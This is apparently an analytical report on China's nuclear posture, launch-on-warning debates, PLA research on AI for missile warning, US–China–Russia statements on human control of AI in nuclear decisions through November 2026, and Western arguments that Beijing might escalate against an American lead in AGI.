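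If sending the order and firing took five minutes, China's leaders would have about five minutes to decide after a radar confirmed the attack. Hans Kristensen, whose estimate Cheng cites, thinks they would have only "a couple of minutes". Early warning would help less against a faster attack, such as the strike from submarines near the coast in Pimpale's scenario, which might leave them no time at all.

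An early warning counterstrike also works only for missiles that already have their warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had fitted about 24 warheads to missiles. With nearly all the others in storage, a counterstrike could save very little of the force from a surprise attack in peacetime. It would matter far more in a crisis, after crews had armed the missiles in their silos.

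### Has China adopted it?

The fullest American study is Logan and Saunders's *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (2025), written for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They found that China had all three elements of a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture: sensors that can detect and track an attack, forces that can fire at short notice, and a command system that can connect the two. They also concluded that the PLA did not appear to have shifted to that posture yet. Defence24's account of the study omits this caveat and describes the old model as ending.

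Cheng goes a little further and judges that China is "likely adopting" the posture. She draws partly on a series of articles from the Rocket Force University of Engineering, which describe early warning counterstrike as a "new form" of active defence that spares China the passive position of replying only after nuclear explosions. The Defense Intelligence Agency also assessed in 2024 that China was integrating its newer silos into such a posture, though nobody outside China knows how many of them.

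The strongest doctrinal evidence is the Academy of Military Sciences' 2013 handbook, which describes a rapid counterattack after China has confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles are on their way but before they explode. The 2020 handbook drops that passage and calls for a relatively high state of alert in ordinary times. Cheng takes the omission to mean that China wants the option without committing to use it. That may be right, but if both including and omitting the idea count as evidence that China has adopted it, the handbooks are of little use for judging whether it has.

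The Rocket Force has raised its readiness. In late 2022 its newspaper began to describe routine duty as wartime duty, with slogans such as "duty is battle" (值班就是战斗). Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist, claimed that units' reaction times had fallen "from days and hours to minutes".

Kristensen and colleagues accept most of these facts but doubt that they amount to a new posture. China has had silos since the early 1980s and always intended to arm and fire their missiles in a crisis before an enemy could destroy them. Faster reactions would also help China disperse its launchers, or retaliate soon after an attack, without launching on warning, and the sensors might eventually serve a missile defence system.

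China can probably launch on warning in some circumstances, and its officers have practised something similar. It is much less certain that Xi has approved a standing plan to do so. The number of silos that hold warheads in peacetime would be a good test, but satellite images can't show what is inside a closed silo.

Chinese officials have not settled whether launching on warning would break the no-first-use pledge. The 2013 handbook treats the two as compatible because the enemy would have fired first. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launch on warning violated the principle and called on every nuclear power to give it up. If China launched on a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first without knowing it.

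### Safeguards against false alarms

Chinese engineers favour technical filters, and Richter and Tom describe one that three researchers suggested in 2021. It combines several radar scans before declaring a detection. The system predicts where a real object should appear in the next scan and ignores signals that do not show up there. Random noise rarely moves like a missile, so this removes many false alarms, but the system has to wait for more scans. Other researchers, at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites.

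Such filters would not help much if a satellite saw a real rocket and the software misjudged where it was going, but a second, different kind of sensor might. Defence24 reports that the Chinese equivalent of "dual phenomenology", the American two-sensor rule, does not appear in CNKI, China's main academic database. That does not prove China lacks such a rule, because its officers could follow the practice under another name or keep it out of print. Richter and Tom suggest looking for separate assessments from each type of sensor, with the merged result serving only as advice, but they found few signs of this in Chinese journals.

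Some Chinese experts do discuss the political risk. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel now at Tsinghua University's CISS, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised their readiness. He was criticising American policy, but Richter and Tom think he was indirectly criticising China's too.

Strict safeguards might reduce the survivability of China's force less than advocates of speed assume. In the earlier silo example, two warheads aimed at each of 320 silos left an average of about 13 intact. If every silo held an armed missile and China had a one-in-five chance of launching them all in time, an average of about 74 missiles would be available for retaliation. With a four-in-five chance, the average would be about 259. Even with the slower, more careful system, an American president would face a 20% risk of retaliation from the whole silo force,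 which should be enough to deter an attack.

Checking a second type of sensor could greatly improve safety. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, one type would be wrong about once every 27 years, while two independent types would be wrong on the same day only about once every 270,000 years. The true gain would be smaller, because real sensors are never fully independent and an enemy could try to deceive both. But it would have to be very much smaller before acting quickly became the better choice.

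Having more missiles also reduces the need to launch quickly. China became interested in launching on warning when its arsenal was small enough that a single strike might have destroyed it. Defence24 argues that the larger force removes most of that justification. Kristensen and colleagues similarly suggest that a bigger and more capable arsenal could make China's leaders less likely to overreact. China still seems to be building both a larger force and the ability to launch on warning, perhaps because different parts of the PLA want them, or because its leaders don't trust either alone.

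### China's own use of AI

The best-documented Chinese work on AI for nuclear-related systems concerns missile warning. In 2017 and 2018, PLA-affiliated researchers published methods for recognising ballistic missiles with a neural network. The 2017 method combined successive observations from several sensors into a single judgement about what the object was. The later work at Korla was part of a design for a complete recognition system.

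These papers describe methods, and nobody has shown that the PLA uses those methods to warn China's leaders of a nuclear attack. The same software could help an interceptor hit a missile. Richter and Tom similarly think that Chinese research on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft is for air and missile defence, not for a nuclear counterstrike.

Rocket Force researchers have also used computer models to plan the force's posture. One 2017 article evaluated a warning-and-counterattack system using RIMER, a technique that draws conclusions from expert rules, each assigned a degree of belief. It described the system using a US Department of Defense framework. The software was a tool for comparing designs, not for commanding missiles.

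CSET's contract notices show that the PLA buys a lot of AI, but they cover military AI in general and so offer limited evidence about nuclear weapons. A contract for image analysis might help find American ships or warn a missile brigade that a satellite is about to pass overhead, and the buyer has good reason not to say which.

| Use | What is documented | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising missiles | PLA-affiliated researchers have published neural-network methods | That China's warning centres use them |
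| Merging satellite and radar data | Researchers at Korla have published a system design | That leaders would see only the merged result |
| Choosing or ordering a nuclear response | Xi and Biden affirmed human control in 2024 | That AI would recommend options to the Central Military Commission |
| Guiding nuclear missiles or helping launchers hide | Chinese authors discuss more autonomous launchers | That nuclear brigades have them |

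China has strong reasons to use AI for at least some of this. One Chinese aviation writer admitted in 2024 that human analysts could not keep up with the growing number of satellite images needed to track stealth aircraft. Warning crews have a similar problem and much less time. The PLA has published a decade of research on merging sensor data and has probably used some of it, but public evidence does not show how much.

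### Survival, status or Taiwan?

Outside experts disagree about why China is building so much. Cunningham writes that policymakers and scholars outside China do not know the reasons, and Cheng adds that even Chinese officials may not know.

Zhang uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s China's leaders have shaped the nuclear force around whichever country they saw as their main adversary. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and eventually judged it sufficient. In his account, the United States has since become the main adversary. This explains how China could be content with a small force for so long and then expand it quickly without announcing a change in strategy.

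The timing of the build-up is harder to explain. The United States was already improving its accurate weapons, sensors and missile defences in the 1990s and 2000s, and in Wu's model China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in both 2000 and 2010. If survivability alone drove the build-up, China had good reason to start earlier. Zhang could answer that China's leaders did not yet see Washington as the main adversary, but that would make a political judgement the trigger and bring his account closer to the main rival explanation.

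That rival explanation comes from Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks the build-up is at least partly about status and political pressure. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his view that Chinese leaders believed looking weak was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted to undermine America's "confidence in its overall dominance". The Carnegie Endowment (2021) had earlier compared this to the Soviet belief that nuclear equality would bring political equality. *The Real Motives for China’s Nuclear Expansion*, published by APLN, a regional security network, also denies that China is expanding "simply" for military-technical purposes.

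Zhao also attributes the nuclear expansion to domestic politics. According to Cheng's summary of Zhao's 2024 study, Xi's circle has become more closed and more dependent on loyalty, so experts have less chance to question a rapid expansion. This would explain why the programme grew so large without much visible debate. It would also make journal articles weaker evidence of the government's nuclear strategy, since Zhao believes many senior officials and experts don't know what that strategy is.

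Beijing has barely acknowledged the silo fields, which is awkward for the political account, because a government that wanted to impress Washington might be expected to publicize them. But China knew that satellites would find 320 silos in open desert, and it has openly paraded its missiles through Beijing. The silence might also help China deny that it is in an arms race. Zhao's newer *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) puts less weight on any master plan and describes a nuclear relationship increasingly shaped by "widening perception gaps".

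Several American commanders have claimed that China wants nuclear parity with the United States. The size of its arsenal does not yet support this, since even 1,500 warheads, the Pentagon's former projection for 2035, would be less than half of today's American stockpile. Cheng thinks China probably does not seek parity. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the Minimum*, similarly argues that China is not seeking numerical superiority, and traces the build-up at least partly to worsening relations, American missile defence and American nuclear doctrine. But China could want more influence without wanting as many warheads as the United States, and Cheng's own research centre suggested in 2023 that the expansion was part of Xi's effort to gain a "dominant position" in the world.

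The case for Taiwan as a motive rests on shorter-range missiles and low-yield warheads. The Pentagon's count of launchers for the DF-26, which can reach Guam but not the continental United States, has risen from 18 in 2018 to 300. Most of the launchers probably have conventional missions, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the DF-26 force has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads. The Pentagon also believes China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. These weapons add almost nothing to China's ability to retaliate against American cities after a first strike. They make more sense as a way to deter limited American nuclear use in a war over Taiwan, or to threaten limited Chinese use.

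The silos are harder to attribute to one motive. If China could certainly retaliate against American cities, an American president would be less willing to risk nuclear war over Taiwan, and China would also gain status. Chinese leaders may never have had to choose between these aims. The survivability account explains the silos, tunnels and warning system best. It doesn't explain the regional weapons well, and it explains the timing of the expansion only when combined with Zhao's argument.

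### How much of this is about AI?

The order of events rules AI out as the origin of some measures.

| Date | Steps to protect the force | Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | New warning radars begin to appear; the Rocket Force's predecessor orders more research on early warning counterstrike and sets up a group to study it | |
| 2013 | The Academy of Military Sciences describes launching before impact | |
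| 2015–2016 | A government white paper promises better early warning; the arsenal begins to expand, by Defence24's dating | First articles in CSET's survey |
| 2018–2019 | | Chen and Zhu, then Cai, discuss AI and the credibility of retaliation |
| March 2020 | Construction of the desert silos begins | |
| 2021 | China tests its orbital glider | PLA Daily opinion piece on drone swarms; military analysts on AI-assisted cyberattacks |
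| 2025 | Tunnelling begins at Yumen | Ding and Jiang on AI and American missile defence |

AI is least likely to explain early warning counterstrike, which the Chinese military was already researching in 2010, before image recognition advanced rapidly and well before the articles about AI. It is less clear whether AI was a reason for the silos. China must have decided to build them some time before March 2020, when some Chinese experts were already worried about AI, but the overlapping dates do not show that Xi had read the articles or cared about them.

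The reasons Chinese officials give also mostly predate concerns about AI. In its 2025 white paper, the government accuses the United States of strengthening its nuclear "war-fighting capabilities" and deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and attack. The Arms Control Association notes that this is about as close as the paper comes to explaining the build-up. In 2013 Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, attributed Chinese doubts about no first use to worries about missile defence and conventional strikes on nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues' list of likely motives for the silos includes surviving a first strike, beating missile defence and national prestige, but not AI.

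AI could still be a reason, even where it isn't named. *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Hooda, 2020) attributes the pressure on China to American precision strike, missile defence and surveillance. In 2010 "surveillance" meant satellites and the people who examined their images. A Chinese planner who uses the word today may well be thinking of software that examines the images automatically, and see no need to write "AI".

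The types of weapon China has chosen don't show whether AI is a reason either. China might build silos, which do not need to be hidden, because it fears that AI will soon find every mobile launcher. It might also build them for reasons unrelated to AI, since silos are easier to keep on alert and would use up American warheads in an attack. China has also kept buying mobile launchers and displayed another new one, the DF-61, in September 2025, so it evidently still expects concealment to work.

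China would probably have built most of what it has built even if American AI had stalled in 2015, because it would still have faced missile defence, precision weapons and bad relations with Washington. The same build-up is harder to imagine without those three. Since 2020, AI has probably made these older dangers look worse, giving the Rocket Force a stronger argument for continuing the build-up.

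Measures aimed specifically at AI would be different, and might include varying the paint and convoy patterns of the PLA's launchers or building decoys that fool several kinds of sensor at once. Kristensen and colleagues describe no such measures in the nuclear brigades, though effective camouflage would be hard to see in a satellite photograph.

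## What do Chinese strategists and officials say about AGI and about limits on AI?

Chinese fears about missiles, submarines and command networks mostly concern AI built for specific military tasks, such as recognising a launcher in a satellite image. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across most intellectual work. A government that expected AGI to determine the balance of power would have far more reason to take risks over it than one worried about better image analysis.

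Chinese specialists on nuclear stability have written mainly about narrower forms of AI. None of the studies by Cai, Ding and Jiang, Chen and Zhu, or Li and Wu bases its argument on AGI. Pimpale connects general AI with a disarming strike, but he wrote in English and mostly about what the United States might build.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai argues in *What is nuclear order?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) that AI-enabled satellites and cyber operations could find hidden nuclear weapons and help an enemy attack them, which would alarm states with small arsenals. He also thinks AI could help stabilise a crisis by improving intelligence and communication. He discusses AI only after missile defence, space and cyberspace, and says more about Starlink, the American satellite network. By his figures, Starlink is due to grow to more than 40,000 satellites, while China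 has about 900 satellites of all kinds.

Chinese strategists may still have written about AGI. The Western surveys looked for texts on military AI or deterrence, and four of the six described earlier cover little or nothing after 2023. The surveys could easily have missed a Chinese paper on AGI and nuclear deterrence, and would certainly have missed a secret one. It is safer to conclude only that Chinese fears for the deterrent don't depend on AGI, since they began when AI could do much less than it can now.

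### AGI as science and as economics

Chinese leaders and scientists do discuss AGI in other settings. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, called for attention to AGI's development and precautions against its risks. A month earlier, the computer scientist Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, had proposed that China treat AGI as the present-day equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. He made the proposal as a member of a national advisory body.

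His proposal resembles the American idea of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional commission on China recommended about 20 months later, in November 2024. Both use a nuclear weapons programme as the model for organising research. Neither comparison implies that AGI would make any country's missiles vulnerable, although a reader in the other country could understandably see it as a threat.

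Zhu also doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, lead to AGI. In a 2017 essay, written before today's models existed, he contrasted a parrot, which repeats what it hears without understanding it, with a crow. The crow drops a nut in the road, lets a car crack it, and works out from the traffic lights when it is safe to collect the food. It understands cause and effect from very few examples and has a goal of its own. Zhu calls this "small data, big task" and thinks research should aim for it. If he is right, an American lead in ever larger language models would not necessarily bring the United States closer to AGI.

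Language models have since done much that a parrot could not, so parts of the 2017 version of the argument are now less convincing. Not everyone in China shares it, either. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has built language models with AGI as his stated goal.

Government policy has put more weight on spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A country can meet such targets with good, cheap models that are not the best in the world. Xi has taken a similar position abroad. At the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation and called AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec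 summit*. Chinese officials have suggested basing the body in Shanghai.

Xi acknowledges a contest with the United States. In Washington on 24 September 2026 he said competition should be healthy and kept within bounds, "a race of catching up with one another", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. He was a guest at the White House and was speaking about the whole relationship, so the remark is weak evidence of his private view of AGI. Still, a leader who wanted to warn Washington that an American lead in AI was intolerable would not talk this way.

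China's chip purchases are another clue to how soon it expects AGI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Beijing expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years, it would presumably buy every chip it was allowed to. But it may also be avoiding a supply that Washington could cut off, and building its own chip industry would make sense if it expected a long race. Bessent was defending export controls, so he had his own reasons to stress China's weakness.

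Xi's public remarks also give little support to the idea that China wants to slow AI down. Hours before Xi spoke in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence" exactly where it was and that this was "China’s position also". In his remarks, Xi neither confirmed nor corrected Trump's account of China's position. He said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development under human control, which is compatible with developing it slowly or as fast as possible.

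"Superintelligence" has also become ambiguous. To AI researchers it means AI far beyond human ability. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the Superintelligence Strategy paper, used it that way on 22 November, when he asked how people could control a system a thousand times more capable than themselves. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. Both uses appear in VOA's article *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. When an American official says that Trump and Xi discussed SI, the two leaders may have discussed chatbots, drones or hacking tools, so the statement is not evidence that Xi has a view on superintelligence.

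### What Beijing has accepted on human control

China's early plans for AI contained almost nothing about nuclear weapons. Saalman found one brief nuclear reference in the 2017 national AI plan, about security at nuclear power plants. At the United Nations in 2021, Chinese diplomats called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" but didn't define which systems were relevant.

For some time Beijing resisted being more specific about nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, urged all countries to promise to keep autonomous systems away from launch decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) recounts that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to make this commitment. That September, about 60 of the 100 countries at a Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but not China, endorsed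 a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that pledged human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

Saalman says China stayed out of the "Call to Action" at the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in 2023, but Reuters reported at the time that China had endorsed it. That document was general, and only China's later refusal in Seoul bears on nuclear weapons.

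Two months after Seoul, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two texts differ in scope, so this was not necessarily a reversal. The Seoul text refers to "all actions" concerning nuclear employment, which could include interpreting a radar signal, preparing a list of options and sending the order. The Peru statement refers to "the decision", which may mean only the moment when a leader chooses. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy was closer to the Seoul wording, since it required a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision.

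China could therefore accept the sentence it agreed with Biden and still use AI to merge its satellite and radar data, as researchers at Korla have proposed. It might also have preferred a statement made with Washington alone, which treats China as an equal, to a document that other governments drafted. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered more.

In its November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government went back to the phrase "relevant weapon systems". Saalman thinks this suggests a posture "subject to ambiguity and change". The change can be read more charitably, since the broader phrase presumably covers nuclear weapons among others, and China has not withdrawn what Xi affirmed in 2024. But it is easier to hold a government to a promise about a named weapon than to one about a category it can define for itself. Neither wording specifies what counts as control.

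Chinese diplomats have shown similar caution about non-nuclear autonomous weapons. In 2024 they told the UN forum on conventional weapons that deciding which of these systems are acceptable requires a legal instrument. A treaty would bind China more tightly than a declaration, but this position leaves the PLA free to continue its work until states conclude one.

### The 2026 talks and the meetings in Shenzhen

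When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and on a new dialogue about AI. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But The Express Tribune reported that a Chinese statement of 26 September referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters little if Washington uses its term to mean ordinary AI, but it could matter if one delegation came to discuss AI smarter than humans and the other came to discuss hacking and labelling rules.

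On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He hoped the talks would prevent misunderstandings, but added that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent.

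Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Vladimir Putin joined them for a separate three-way meeting. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". That wording is much broader than the 2024 statement, since it would cover a drone choosing a tank to attack as well as a president ordering a nuclear launch. In the same interview, he also described a narrower rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that rule, a person could order the start of an air campaign and leave software to pick thousands of targets.

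VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* quotes more of the Chinese account, in which Xi asks for closer communication and coordination against AI's security risks. Xi does not single out military decisions in these passages. So Bessent may have reported a real private understanding, or he may have turned a general remark into a more definite commitment than Xi intended.

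| Date | Who made or reported the commitment | What people must do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | China, at the UN | Keep control | "Relevant weapon systems" |
| September 2024 | About 60 countries, without China | Keep control and be involved | All actions concerning nuclear employment |
| November 2024 | Xi and Biden | Keep control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | China, in its white paper | Keep control | "Relevant weapon systems" |
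| November 2026 | Bessent, on what Trump and Xi agreed | Be involved | Any military decision, or any major operation |
| November 2026 | Xi, as Chinese state media reported him | Keep control | AI in general |

Being involved is also a weaker requirement than being in control, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation every ten seconds is involved in each decision but may control none of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He thinks the PLA wants AI partly to act faster than its enemies, which would add to that pressure. Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators will struggle to know which decisions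 to reserve for humans.

AI in nuclear command systems had seemed likely to come up at the three-way meeting. According to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, the South China Morning Post reported beforehand that working teams from China, Russia and the United States had spent weeks discussing a possible commitment, with this as their main focus. Glavnoe's *США, Китай і Росія готують переговори про ШІ та ядерну зброю*, a longer Ukrainian account of the same report, quotes a source who thought a commitment would be easy to reach because it would mostly repeat existing positions. Russia was the most reluctant. It had never publicly supported the American and Chinese formula on human control and was wary of formal limits on its command systems.

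The joint declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. Neither The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) nor a Chinese account, City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, lists AI among the declaration's contents. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the three leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but it quotes no text and mentions no commitment on nuclear command.

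These reports don't contradict Bessent, because he was describing the meeting between Trump and Xi. Trump himself said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. None of the reports explains why the three governments did not put even an easy result in writing. Russia's caution may be the reason, or the governments may have run out of time in a meeting of about 70 minutes. The 2024 statement remains the only joint statement by Chinese and American leaders that specifically covers AI and nuclear use.

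### Why limit AI but not warheads?

China has been willing to discuss AI but has refused to negotiate limits on its warheads. In Shenzhen, Xi called for a world without nuclear weapons, but China still insists that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it accepts any ceiling, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Bessent described a "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026), but it produced no announced limits.

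The two positions are consistent if China's leaders fear that a smaller arsenal might not survive an attack. The first section gave the number of surviving weapons as N × (1 − p), where N is the size of the force and p is the chance of losing each weapon. A ceiling on warheads keeps N down, while a limit on the AI an attacker uses to find and hit targets would keep p down. A country that expects to be attacked first therefore wants the limit on AI and has reason to avoid the ceiling on warheads.

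If China kept 620 warheads and the United States could destroy 95% of them, about 31 would survive. If American AI raised the share destroyed to 98%, only about 12 would survive. China would then need about 1,550 warheads for 31 to survive, which a treaty freezing its force at 620 would forbid.

Equal percentage cuts would weaken China's ability to retaliate. If both countries halved their stockpiles, the United States would still have about six warheads for every Chinese one, but the number of Chinese warheads expected to survive a U.S. attack would fall from 31 to about 16. This helps explain why Beijing wants the larger powers to cut first, which would reduce U.S. options for attack without reducing China's ability to retaliate.

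Verifying a warhead treaty could also make China's weapons more vulnerable, because inspectors need to know where the weapons are and which silos are full, and the same information would help an attacker. At consultations in November 2023, American officials pressed China for more transparency. The talks made little progress, and China later suspended them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

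Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Glavnoe's article reports that before Shenzhen, China itself proposed talks on nuclear transparency as a more limited alternative to arms control. Beijing may have meant openness about policy, not about the location of missiles. One source said Beijing saw progress on nuclear issues as a way to steady relations with Washington. The European Council on Foreign Relations also credits China with voluntarily notifying other countries before its missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although other governments criticised the July 2026 test because China had not given the standard notice.

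A less sympathetic explanation is that each position serves China's interests. Limits on AI would restrain a technology in which the United States leads, while refusing a ceiling on nuclear weapons lets China keep expanding its arsenal. A government that wanted nuclear weapons for status or to coerce Taiwan would also refuse a ceiling, and would have good reason to say it was protecting a small deterrent.

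One way to tell these motives apart would be to offer China a limit that left room for a secure force. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China would be unlikely to exceed New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher. Adding 72 missile tubes on six submarines and about 20 bombers to the Pentagon's estimate of 550 intercontinental launchers gives a total of about 642, which is consistent with his view. If Beijing feared mainly for its ability to retaliate, it might accept such a limit, perhaps in return for limits on missile defence. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since China might worry that 700 would be too few against future American AI.

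Beijing's own main proposal, made in July 2024, is that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a treaty or issue a statement on "mutual no-first-use of nuclear weapons". According to the proposal's text, in EIN Presswire's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, China had circulated a draft treaty as early as 1994. On paper, such a treaty would require little change from China, which already claims to follow the policy, but the United States would have to give up a threat that it uses to reassure its allies. Critics say nobody could enforce the treaty. It would also leave every American sensor and missile in place, so a Chinese planner who feared a disarming strike would still have to prepare for one.

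The AI limits agreed so far have a similar weakness. Even if American leaders keep their promise that a human will decide on nuclear use, AI can still search satellite pictures for launchers, follow submarines and help interceptors tell warheads from decoys. The promise makes an American launch by mistake less likely, but it doesn't lower p. Fear for the arsenal is therefore a much better explanation for why China might want strict limits on AI than for why it accepted this one. China probably accepted human control because it gave up little by doing so, since its leaders don't want a machine, or anyone else, to take the decision from them.

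To protect China's missiles, a limit on AI would have to cover reconnaissance and targeting. The United States would be reluctant to agree because it wants the same software to find conventional missiles and ships, and China would have to give up software that its own forces want. Neither country could easily check what the other was running, because inspectors can count silos from space but can't see whether a satellite's software can recognise a launcher.

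Jiang sees the 2024 statement as a precedent on which the two countries, or all five recognised nuclear powers, could build rules for AI in the nuclear field. He wants technical experts and private companies in the talks because traditional arms control has no good way to verify software. If negotiation fails, he suggests that each country review its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail by accident. Glavnoe's article lists, among the less likely results of the Shenzhen talks, a ban on cyberattacks, or attacks using AI, against nuclear command systems. Such a ban would address a Chinese fear more directly than human control does. But the owner of such a system may be unable to tell spying from sabotage, so the two governments would also have to agree on whether to allow spying.

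## Why do some analysts predict that Beijing would escalate rather than fall far behind in AGI?

The Chinese statements on AGI described so far contain no threat to attack a country that develops it first. The prediction that Beijing would escalate comes mainly from Western researchers, who reason from what any great power might do if a rival were about to overwhelm it. Most of them write more about superintelligence than AGI, because they expect AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence could soon follow.

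In the strongest version of this prediction, American AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and a lead of a few months grows into a lead of years. Chinese intelligence notices, and Beijing concludes that the United States will soon be able to find China's missiles, shut down its command network and intercept anything it still manages to fire. Beijing also believes that no promise could bind a country that powerful and that China would be unable to resist it later. It therefore launches a limited attack on a few American data centres while it still can, judging that this might prevent the United States from gaining such power and that Washington might not start a nuclear war over destroyed buildings.

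This would be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A government launches a pre-emptive attack when it believes a rival is about to attack. Some of these writers use the two terms interchangeably.

"Escalation" can mean very different things here.

| Variant | What China might do | Main difficulty for China |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Hack training runs, or hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables or power | The delay may be short |
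| Conventional strikes | Hit data centres and power stations with missiles or smuggled drones | It would be an open attack on American soil |
| Nuclear threats | Warn that the race could lead to nuclear war | Washington may think it is bluffing |
| Nuclear use | Hit AI sites with nuclear weapons, or explode one high above the country to wreck electronics | The United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons |

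Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks a similar list by severity, adding the assassination of leading AI researchers, and thinks the likelihood falls greatly from hacking to nuclear use. But the US could mistake a conventional missile strike for a nuclear one, because China's intercontinental missiles are nuclear weapons and American crews watching one approach could not tell that it carried a conventional warhead.

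### From sabotage to war

The best-known version of this prediction comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), respectively an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google, and the Meta executive mentioned in the previous section. They predict that if one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals might begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically strike data centres as a last resort. Broader hostilities could follow, which might mean anything from limited war to nuclear war.

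MAIM is meant to deter. If every government knows that its rivals can wreck its project, none should attempt one, and the attacks should never happen. So Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly predict a standoff. They think China would act if the United States went ahead anyway, but they base this on the interests of great powers in general, not on Chinese writing about AGI.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if an American superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would rationally see the project to build it as a threat to their existence. Either might attack with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project,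 or thought they could win the race themselves.

But this argument is conditional. Katzke and Futerman are criticising Americans who want to race, and to show where that position leads, they adopt its assumptions that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and well informed. They say explicitly that they do not argue for either assumption, so anyone who cites them as evidence that China would attack would need to defend both.

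Their evidence about China is also thin. They cite studies by Kaufman and Waidelich and the Carnegie Endowment to show that Chinese strategists value "asymmetric strategic stability", then infer that superintelligence would destroy it. But Kaufman and Waidelich did not list AI among the threats that worried Chinese writers. The military planners they say suggested limited nuclear strikes are Russian. They also cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the players weren't putting their own cities at risk.

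*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) grants many of the same assumptions for the sake of argument. It lists preventive war among five possible catastrophes from AI, and considers such a war especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. It adds that war could start by mistake. If the United States began hiding its AI projects, China might wrongly conclude that a data centre was training the most advanced system yet, and fire missiles at it.

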